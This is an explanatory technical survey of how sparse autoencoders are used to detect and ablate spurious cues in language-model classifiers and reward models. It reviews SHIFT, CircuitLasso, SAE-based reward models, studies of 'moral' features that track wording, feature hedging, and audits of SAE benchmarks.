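Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without texts labelled for the cue in question. It is a separate model that learns to express each of a language model's hidden states as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Researchers call these vectors features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as polite wording or female pronouns. A developer can list the features that most influence a classifier's output and look for ones unrelated to the norm.

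### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state *x* into a long list of activations, one for each feature:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*Wx* + *c*).

The matrix *W* and the vector *c* are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each activation *f*ᵢ by its feature's vector *v*ᵢ, which has length 1, and adds a constant vector *b*:

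*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + …

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rewritten hidden state is from the original. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero. Without it, the SAE could spread every hidden state over thousands of features, and individual features would not have to be interpretable. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations.

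The error term, *x* − *x̂*, is the part of the hidden state that the features fail to reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the hidden states had dimensions, but the error term still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the hidden states. A classifier can use information in the error term, and a developer who looks only at the features will miss it.

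In an invented example, the hidden state for "He politely stole it" is (3.9, 2.3). The SAE has a feature for polite wording, with vector (1, 0), and one for taking things without permission, with vector (0.6, 0.8). Their activations are 2 and 3, and all other activations and *b* are zero. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4), which leaves an error term of (0.1, −0.1).

### Labelling a feature and estimating its effect

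SAE features come unlabeled, so researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a feature in GPT-2 that was active on "himself", "itself" and "myself". They checked their label by editing the sentence "He said that himself was hungry". The feature's activation on "himself" was 1.35, and it fell to 0 when they replaced the word with "him".

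An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so language models often label them. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested whether such labels predict when a feature activates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a label from the ten texts that activated a feature most. It was then given ten new texts, five of which activated the feature, and used the label to predict which ones did.

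Even an accurate label shows only that the hidden states encode the labeled property. To test whether a classifier uses a feature, researchers ablate it, usually by setting its activation to zero, and run the rest of the classifier on the modified hidden states. They leave the error term in place so that nothing else changes.

Suppose the classifier in the example calculates its logit for "acceptable" as *x*₁ − 2*x*₂, which gives −0.7. Ablating the politeness feature subtracts (2, 0) from the hidden state and lowers the logit to −2.7, so the feature had raised it by 2. Ablating the theft feature subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and raises the logit to 2.3, so that feature had lowered it by 3. Linear erasure of the direction (1, 0) would instead subtract 3.9 from *x*₁, including 1.8 that belongs to the theft feature.

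Ablating every feature in every layer separately would take far too long. Researchers therefore estimate each feature's contribution as its activation times the gradient:

contribution of feature *i* ≈ *f*ᵢ × (change in output per unit of *f*ᵢ).

The estimate is 2 × 1 = 2 for the politeness feature and 3 × (0.6 − 2 × 0.8) = −3 for the theft feature. Both match the ablation results exactly because this classifier is linear. A single backward pass, which computes the gradients, gives the estimates for all features at once.

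The estimate can be wrong in a real network, for the same reason that gradient times input can miss an important word. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate in most of the model but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten steps between the feature's actual activation and zero, as integrated gradients does.

Features that correlate with a cue are not always the ones with the largest estimated effects. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) selected features in the language model Gemma-2-9B by correlation and by estimated effect, then ablated them. Ablating the features selected by estimated effect reduced racial and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model worse at recognising names. For bias related to education, selecting by correlation worked better. A developer may therefore need to try both methods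 and compare the results.

### SHIFT step by step

Marks and colleagues used these tools in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which removes a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue. They tested it on short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could predict every label from gender alone. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

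The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M's hidden states. On the balanced test data, it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right about 99% of male professors and female nurses but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses.

SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's error on the training data, adding up the effects over all the tokens in a biography and averaging over biographies. Keep the features with the largest effects. Here there were 67, and Marks and colleagues call these features and the connections between them a circuit.
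2. Have a person inspect each feature, using the texts that activate it most and the words whose predicted probability changes most when it is ablated. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. One example was a feature that promoted words associated with women in women's biographies.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data without those features.

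The table shows the results on the balanced data, in percent. For gender, 50 is ideal because it means the output is unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by a person | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by measured link to gender | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
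| 55 neurons ablated, chosen by measured link to gender | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Ablation produced most of the improvement but didn't completely remove the effect of gender. Judging by the figures, the classifier was still about 8 points more accurate on male professors and female nurses than on the other two groups. Retraining halved this gap, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data. With most of the gender information gone, the classifier had to rely more on words about the job.

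The concept bottleneck is an older method that classifies a text using only how similar its hidden state is to each concept on a list. It did clearly worse than SHIFT on Pythia-70M.

The comparison with neurons, the individual numbers in a hidden state, tests whether the SAE is necessary. The researchers had planned to judge neurons by hand too but could interpret almost none of them, so they used the gender labels to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Despite this advantage, the output still matched gender 73.2% of the time after they ablated those neurons.

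Circuits made of neurons are also much larger than those made of SAE features. In the 2025 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues studied how models choose between singular and plural verbs. About 100 features and error terms explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding numbers were about 500 and 50,000. The comparison somewhat favors the SAEs, because each error term is a whole vector but counts as one component.

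The researchers' own choice of features did as well on average as the choice based on gender labels, and 13 points better on the worst group. They conclude that human judgement was highly informative. This may be right, but each method picked 55 features from the same 67, so the two sets shared at least 43. Ablating 55 randomly chosen features from the circuit would better show how much the judgement contributed.

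SHIFT's main advantage is that it needs no gender labels or examples of male nurses or female professors. Amnesic probing and LEACE both need labels for the cue, and someone has to think of the cue before they can write a counterfactual edit. With SHIFT, a person only has to recognise the cue after seeing its features. But the researchers built the biased training data themselves and knew that the cue was gender. Someone inspecting a moral-judgment model would have to decide, for example, whether a feature for family words reflects a real moral consideration or a habit of one internet forum.

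### Was the test too easy?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the biographies are too simple to show that SAEs are useful. Of the 55 ablated features, 10 came from the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined information from different tokens. Ablating only these 10 gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, nearly as good as ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

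If the cue is mostly in individual words, a developer can delete those words. The post removed pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased training data and trained a linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia-70M. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, which is slightly better than SHIFT with retraining, and it didn't need an SAE. But on the layer that Marks and colleagues used, the same approach reached only 86.5%.

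The criticism is convincing for this dataset, but as its authors point out, it doesn't show that SHIFT is a bad method. A fair test would need a cue that no word list can capture, such as formality or agreement with the user. Other researchers have since turned SHIFT into a benchmark for comparing SAEs, though the benchmark has its own faults.

### Specialised SAEs

SHIFT can remove a cue only if the SAE has features for it. An SAE trained on general web text tends to learn common concepts and miss rare ones. For example, it might have no feature for a habit of the *Goofus & Gallant* writers.

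Muhamed and colleagues addressed this by training the SAEs further on relevant text. They used only five biographies to search a large general text collection for similar passages, and retrieved 8 million tokens. After this training, 908 features were noticeably active on the biographies, up from 602. They also specialised an SAE in toxic text, and its features covered more of the rare words there, which could help with inspecting a toxicity filter.

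| SAE used in SHIFT | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| General, cut to one eighth of its features | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Cut to one eighth, then specialised | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |

The comparison behind the 12.5-point gain on the worst group may not be fair, because some of the gain may come from a different way of choosing features. Muhamed and colleagues chose the features to ablate by their measured link to gender in balanced data, and tried between 1 and 200 of them. Their figures for the general SAE are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement. After retraining, the advantage of the specialised SAE shrank to half a point (89.5% against 89.0%).

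With the reduced SAE, which was missing seven eighths of the features, ablation left much of the classifier's reliance on gender in place, and retraining raised worst-group accuracy only to 57.1%. A developer who inspects every feature in such an SAE and finds nothing suspicious could still have a biased classifier.

### CircuitLasso and larger models

Yin and colleagues developed CircuitLasso, a faster alternative. For the biographies, it averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a text and trains a new linear classifier on these averages. A penalty on the size of the weights keeps most of them close to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights and sets those related to gender to zero.

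CircuitLasso took 37 seconds of computing time on Pythia-70M, compared with 258 for SHIFT, and 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908. These times exclude the human inspection, which probably takes longer than either computation. CircuitLasso also selected slightly fewer features than SHIFT (41 to 59, depending on the model, compared with 49 to 71).

The table gives accuracy on profession, followed by worst-group accuracy.

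| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |

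Ablation alone worked much less well on the Gemma models than on Pythia. SHIFT reduced the match with gender to about 52%, so the classifiers had mostly stopped using gender, but they still did not recognise professions well. The original weights had probably depended so heavily on gender that little else was left after ablation. Retraining fixed this, so it seems necessary for larger models.

The SAE methods' advantage over the concept bottleneck also nearly disappeared on the largest model. The concept bottleneck's worst-group accuracy was 91.5%, the same as CircuitLasso with retraining and slightly higher than SHIFT with retraining.

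CircuitLasso is also less suited than SHIFT to inspecting an existing classifier. Its weights describe a new classifier that it trains on the features, and the existing one may rely on different cues. SHIFT measures effects in the existing classifier.

CircuitLasso can also link features in different layers, but it uses regression rather than intervening in the model, so its links show only associations. In GPT-2, Yin and colleagues found a link from a feature for hunger and thirst to one for "himself" and "itself". They attribute it to sentences in the dataset that contain both.

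### Safety features in reward models

The Alignment Forum post suggests applying SHIFT to reward models, for example to make them reward flattery less, and its authors knew of nobody who had tried this. In *SAFER*, a related study, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, then trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the models' hidden states.

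To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the preferred answers (*h*⁺) and all the rejected ones (*h*⁻) and calculated

*s* = (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)/(*h*⁺ + *h*⁻ + *C*).

The constant *C* is the average of *h*⁺ + *h*⁻ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. For example, a feature with totals of 300 and 60 gets a score of 240/400 = 0.6 when *C* is 40. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores from 1 to 5 for their relevance to safety. The researchers kept the 32 features that got a 5.

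The top-ranked feature had a score of 0.59, and GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. This label is strange because a positive score means that the feature was more active in the preferred answers. One possible explanation is that the feature also responds to answers that mention a harm in order to reject it.

Shi and colleagues tested the features by altering the training data. They scored each pair of answers by how much more active the safe features were, and how much less active the unsafe ones were, in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard benchmark after they swapped 5% of the pairs.

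| How they chose the pairs to swap | Safety (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Choosing pairs by their features damaged safety the most and left ordinary chat intact, so the features identify the examples from which the model learns about safety. Swapping 0.5% of the pairs lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores instead raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one.

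This is evidence about the training data. The researchers didn't ablate the features in a trained reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much its reward depends on any of them. They also report no spurious cue. They used the GPT-4o ratings to discard features that separate preferred from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety, and those are the features to inspect for spurious cues. A developer could take the features with large scores and low ratings, ablate each one, and see whether the reward changes.

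Even this would miss some cues. A feature for "I'm sorry, but I can't" would probably get a high safety rating, since refusals are often the right answer to a harmful request. A reward model that relied on the phrase could still favour an answer that contains it but then gives the harmful instructions.

### A reward built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built an SAE into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama language model's layers and passes the final token's hidden state through an SAE encoder. The reward is a weighted sum of the activations:

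reward = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Each feature's contribution is exactly its weight times its activation, so it does not have to be estimated. The sum of these contributions also has no error term, because the reward depends on the hidden state only through the features.

This transparency did not make the model less accurate. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

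GPT-4o labelled the features using texts that activated them. Features for ethical considerations and for calculations and programming had positive weights, while features for offensive language and for harmful advice had negative ones. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. This raised the rewards for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed the rewards for other answers, so the feature was fairly specific to safety.

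Like *SAFER*, the paper describes relevant features and doesn't identify a spurious cue, but some of its examples look like candidates. One text that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was the stock closing phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," which has no ethical content. Because the feature has a positive weight, the phrase may raise the reward of any answer that ends with it. The feature for calculations might similarly raise the reward of an answer that looks technical, whether or not the calculation is correct.

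An invariance test could easily check either suspicion. If the closing phrase does raise the reward, setting the feature's weight to zero would remove the feature's contribution to that increase, but also its contribution to the reward for genuine ethical content.

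## Do ablated features mean what their labels say?

In SHIFT, a person decides which features to ablate based on what they think each feature means. Suppose a feature in a moral-judgment model is active on texts about theft and cruelty, so a developer labels it "moral content" and keeps it. If the feature actually responds to a word that is common in those texts, the developer has kept a spurious cue. Several studies have checked such labels and found that many were wrong or too narrow.

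### Moral content or the word "morally"?

The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and ends in the word "morally". A component that affects a language model's answer could respond to any of these properties. To separate these properties, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses minimal pairs, each a better and a worse version of the same short phrase.

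| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Other normative | 107 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The "other normative" pairs concern prudence, manners, aesthetic quality or the use of evidence. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with the intended choice of better version and kind of standard. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the other normative pairs 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the difference is.

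Fourteen Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then completed each phrase in two forms, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". The researchers scored each completion by adding the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "justified", and subtracting those of 14 negative words, such as "wrong". A model's preference for the better version of a pair is that version's score minus the other's. None of these models was trained as a norm classifier, but developers often build norm classifiers on general language models like these.

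### Features that follow a word

Liga and colleagues had 14 SAEs covering seven of the models. They first used a common method to search for moral features, comparing moral prompts that ended in "is morally" with neutral prompts that mostly ended in phrases like "is typically". They found between 37 and 222 features per SAE. They then swapped the last words. The table shows the average activation of the 91 features found in one SAE for Llama-3.2-1B.

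| Prompts | Original ending | Swapped ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 ("typically") |
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 ("morally") |

The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 SAEs. When "morally" was present, descriptive phrases activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. For example, "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them almost as strongly as a phrase about mocking a child. Without the word, activation on the moral phrases fell to 1% to 33% of its previous level. Replacing "morally" with "ethically" produced about four fifths of the activation, "socially" about half, and "logically" about a third. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" had almost no effect, so these features mostly detect a moral word at the current position.

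A stricter search compared moral pairs with other normative pairs and found some features that were more specific to moral content. In prompts without the word "morally", ablating these features weakened the preference on moral pairs by 5% to 10% in 4 of 10 SAEs and had little effect on the other pairs. The researchers selected the features on one half of the pairs and measured the effect on the other half, so selection does not explain this result.

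The SAEs also missed most of what distinguishes a better phrase from a worse one. They reconstructed each prompt fairly well, but in the original pairs they explained a median of 4% of the difference between the two prompts' hidden states. For the new pairs with "morally", 13 of the 14 SAEs did worse than assuming no difference. Much of the information behind a moral verdict may therefore be in the SAEs' error term.

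### Heads that serve every kind of evaluation

The researchers also used activation patching to look for moral attention heads. They ran a model on the worse version of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output on the better version, and measured how much the score changed. In each model, they selected the ten heads whose effects differed most between the original moral pairs and descriptive controls.

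On the new pairs, these heads were no more important for moral judgments than for other normative ones. The ratio of their share of the total effect on moral pairs to their share on other normative pairs was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the word "morally" was present and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) when it was absent.

The heads do affect the models' scores, however. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs with average values and tested the models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, such as "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". This removed 37% to 39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, while doing the same to ten random heads removed 1% to 3%. When the models picked between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of using an evaluative word, replacing the selected heads' outputs had a larger effect than every random set in only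 about half of the models.

So "moral" is too narrow a label for these heads, and "judging conduct" may be too narrow as well. In prompts without "morally", the heads were just as important for phrases about winning or losing a raffle, which involve no conduct to judge.

Removing the heads would weaken a classifier's objections to both rudeness and cruelty, which is a problem if the developer wants it to ignore only rudeness. The models do encode the difference, since they chose the same standard as the annotators for 81% to 92% of prompts when completing "… is a matter of". But erasing the direction associated with moral words weakened the moral preference by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models, so their verdicts depend little on that information.

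### Three ways to overstate how specific a component is

Liga and colleagues trace the misleading first impressions to three errors that could affect any search for features or heads.

Comparing raw effects is misleading when all the effects are larger on one set of prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on controls, but it is very unlikely that almost every head is specialised for morality. The average effect of all heads was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs. Dividing each head's effect by the sum of all heads' effects on the same pair corrects for this. For example, a head with an effect of 0.09 out of a total of 0.9 on a moral pair, and 0.04 out of 0.4 on a control pair, has a 10% share in both cases.

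Controls worded differently from the test prompts cause another error. The original controls ended in phrases like "is typically" and had different answer words. When the researchers instead used normative pairs that also ended in "is morally", the ratio of average effects fell from 2.25 to 1.03. The same error made the features seem to encode norms in general, because far more of them separated moral from neutral prompts than separated moral from other normative prompts. Swapping the last words showed that the features mostly tracked the wording.

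Testing components on the data used to select them also exaggerates their specificity, because some will have scored highly by luck. Testing on new pairs avoids this problem, but the heads may still slightly favour the kind of pair used to select them. The researchers therefore also selected heads on normative pairs. With "morally" present, ten heads selected on half of the moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the other moral pairs as on normative ones. Ten heads selected on normative pairs favoured normative pairs by a factor of 1.01. After allowing for this selection effect, almost no moral preference remained.

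### Why sparsity favours simple cues

Features for reasoning have a similar problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. No feature passed all the tests, but the standard was strict because a feature had to be stable under any change of style.

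They say this happens because the sparsity penalty favours a cue that always looks the same over an idea that can take many forms. They model a hidden state as a cue with strength *a* in one direction, plus varied content with strength *b* spread over many other directions. If the SAE's feature vectors are at right angles to each other, the penalty *λ* shrinks every activation by *λ*/2 and sets any activation smaller than that to zero.

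Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, the content is spread over 100 directions, and *λ* is 0.4. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared size. The content has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction, and most values are below the cutoff of 0.2, so on average only about 1% of its squared size remains. The model is much simpler than a real SAE, but it shows how a feature for the word "morally" could be easier to learn than one for moral wrongness, which takes many forms.

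### Feature hedging

Another problem comes from the reconstruction loss. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few features tends to mix correlated properties into one feature. The paper calls this hedging because the SAE reconstructs two properties imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

For example, suppose each hidden state for the invented "politely" dataset contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the deed is acceptable, the second is 1 if "politely" is present, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose also that an SAE has a single feature plus a constant vector, and is trained without a sparsity penalty. If the two properties were independent, the best feature vector would be (1, 0), which represents only whether the deed is acceptable. But 200 of the 220 descriptions with "politely" are acceptable, so the best vector is about (0.84, 0.55). Using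 it instead of (1, 0) lowers the average squared error from 0.172 to 0.113.

A developer would see that this feature is most active on acceptable deeds, label it "acceptable behaviour" and keep it. The classifier could then still use politeness through that feature. Ablating the feature would also remove much of the information about the deed. This is a drawback of specialising an SAE on the classifier's own training data, where the cue and the label tend to occur together.

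A strong sparsity penalty can prevent hedging when two properties are only weakly correlated. In the toy experiments of Chanin and colleagues, it did not help when one property occurred only with the other, or when the two tended not to occur together. In the second case, the feature included a negative amount of the missing property.

They looked for hedging in real language models by adding 64 features to trained SAEs, continuing the training, and measuring how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. An old feature that had contained part of a new one should lose that part. They found some hedging in every SAE they tested, including those with 65,536 features, and the most in narrow SAEs.

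Making the SAE wider reduces hedging but makes a different fault, called absorption, more likely. For example, a feature for American cities may stop activating on "New York" because a more specific feature activates instead. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring small subsets of the features to reconstruct the hidden state on their own, but each subset is a narrow SAE and therefore hedges more. Giving these subsets less weight in training improved most test scores but did not eliminate either fault.

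### A misleading score for removing spurious cues

Developers who want to use SHIFT also have to choose an SAE. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of tests, includes an automated version of SHIFT called Spurious Correlation Removal. It trains a linear classifier on data in which a cue always goes with the label, ablates the *N* features whose average activation differs most with the cue, and measures accuracy on balanced data. The score is

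(*A*_abl − *A*_base)/(*A*_oracle − *A*_base),

where *A*_base is the accuracy before ablation, *A*_abl the accuracy afterwards, and *A*_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The figures of Marks and colleagues for human-selected features would give (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

Chanin (2026) audited this score in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends against using it, partly because it is noisy. Chanin tested the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. The average score was 0.174 with ten ablated features and 0.351 with 500. From the variation between runs, Chanin calculated that the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.031 with ten features, or 0.086 with 500, to be distinguishable from noise.

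The score can also fall as an SAE trains. With ten ablated features, it fell in two of the four SAEs that Chanin followed through training. With 500, an untrained SAE scored better than a trained one.

Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so Chanin also used artificial hidden states built from 16,384 known vectors. Chanin could then measure how closely the features of 35 trained SAEs matched the true ones, and compare that match with the score.

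| Features ablated | Rank correlation between score and true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

When the test ablated many features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even when it ablated only ten, a perfect SAE made from the true vectors scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a good SAE represents the cue with one or two features, so most of the other ablated features carry information the classifier needs. A poor SAE may spread the cue over many features, in which case ablating more of them helps.

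The score carries some information, since it fell from 0.208 to about zero when Chanin shuffled an SAE's feature vectors. With ten features, its correlation with true quality was positive in most of the artificial settings, but it ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants, each with only five trained SAEs. The audit doesn't test SHIFT itself, in which a person chooses the features. Still, a developer who picks the SAE with the best score could get one that is worse for the job.

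### Pruning features that look spurious

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to the one a developer faces. They compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes trained on hidden states across 113 classification tasks. The SAE probes gave no consistent advantage, even with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than logistic regression under distribution shift.

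The researchers suspected that the SAE probes relied on spurious features. They chose three tasks on which the probes had performed poorly under distribution shift and took the eight most informative features for each. One language model described the features, and another ranked them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved two of the probes by 0.024 and 0.052 in AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The researchers concluded that all eight features were necessary for the third task.

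These gains were small compared with the loss under distribution shift. In one of the two tasks that improved, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The most relevant feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", described a relevant property but did not indicate that the feature missed the French phrase. A feature labelled "insults" might likewise cover only English insults, and ablating irrelevant features would not fix that.

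Automatic labels can also be wrong. A language model labelled one feature as names of researchers and scientific authors, but the feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989.

The study also succeeded in finding a spurious cue that nobody had planted. On a task of distinguishing human from AI-written text, an SAE feature that mostly activated on full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The researchers checked the data and found that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They found the same cue with logistic regression, by applying it to 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where its score was highest. But an SAE separates a classifier's evidence into several candidate cues, while a single probe shows only their combined effect, and many SAEs already have public labels.

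### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

A study of reward signals shows several of these problems together. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers, hoping to find features for good reasoning.

The features that best separated the two groups of answers had a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means compact, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones. A high score was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen these features for separating the same answers. Across all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. A general-purpose SAE trained without the rewarded answers yielded no such features.

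Much of the difference between high-reward and low-reward texts was whether the answer was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length, the presence of a box and whether the reasoning section had ended reached an AUC of 0.70, though this varied a lot between test splits. A simple classifier based on words and phrases reached 0.75 on held-out text without using hidden states.

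Completeness may be a legitimate cue for the reward, since an unfinished solution is usually worse. But labeling them "good reasoning" would be a mistake, because a developer who then increased the features' weight in a reward model might reward neatly boxed wrong answers.

### What the results leave standing

The gains that Marks and colleagues measured on balanced data hold regardless of what the ablated features represent. The studies above cast doubt on the explanation for such gains, and on any similar claim that hasn't been tested on balanced data.

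Good evidence also supports SHIFT's method of choosing candidate features by their estimated effect. Many of the failed labels instead came from comparing activations on two sets of texts. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared the two approaches. In cases where ablation had an effect, gradients correctly predicted whether it would raise or lower the output 91% to 97% of the time, while linear probes did so only 17% to 35% of the time. In one example, ablating the feature most strongly associated with the answer "Turkish" had almost no effect, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the answer's probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

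Labels are also more reliable for simple features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that activate on only one token. Ablating such a feature lowered the model's logit for that token in 178 of 208 tests across models, layers and types of SAE. With one family of SAEs, though, the token almost always stayed close to its original rank among possible next tokens, apparently because other features carried the same information. A small effect from one ablation therefore doesn't show that a classifier ignores the cue.

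This makes SAEs better suited to finding word-like cues than to proving that a classifier understands a norm. A feature that tracks the word "morally" is useful in a search for spurious cues, provided it is labeled "the word 'morally'". Style and other diffuse cues are harder to find because sparsity and hedging can hide them.

Most of the errors are fairly easy to address. If a developer has labelled a feature "cruelty", they can insert the words that most activate it into harmless sentences and rewrite cruel sentences without those words. The activation should stay low on the harmless sentences and high on the cruel ones. The comparison texts should have the same format as the originals, and the developer should select features on one set of texts and measure their effects on another. Ablating the same number of random features provides a baseline, as in amnesic probing. A simple word-based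 classifier shows whether the distinction requires an SAE.

Retraining the SAE is another check, but it takes more compute. Chanin cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a way to test whether this matters in vision models. It ablates a feature in one SAE and its closest match in another, then compares the changes in the output. It also tries combinations of features, since one SAE may use several features for what another represents with one.

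None of these checks can reveal a cue that the SAE failed to capture and left in the error term. After ablating the features for "politely", a developer should therefore insert the word into new descriptions and see whether the score still changes.
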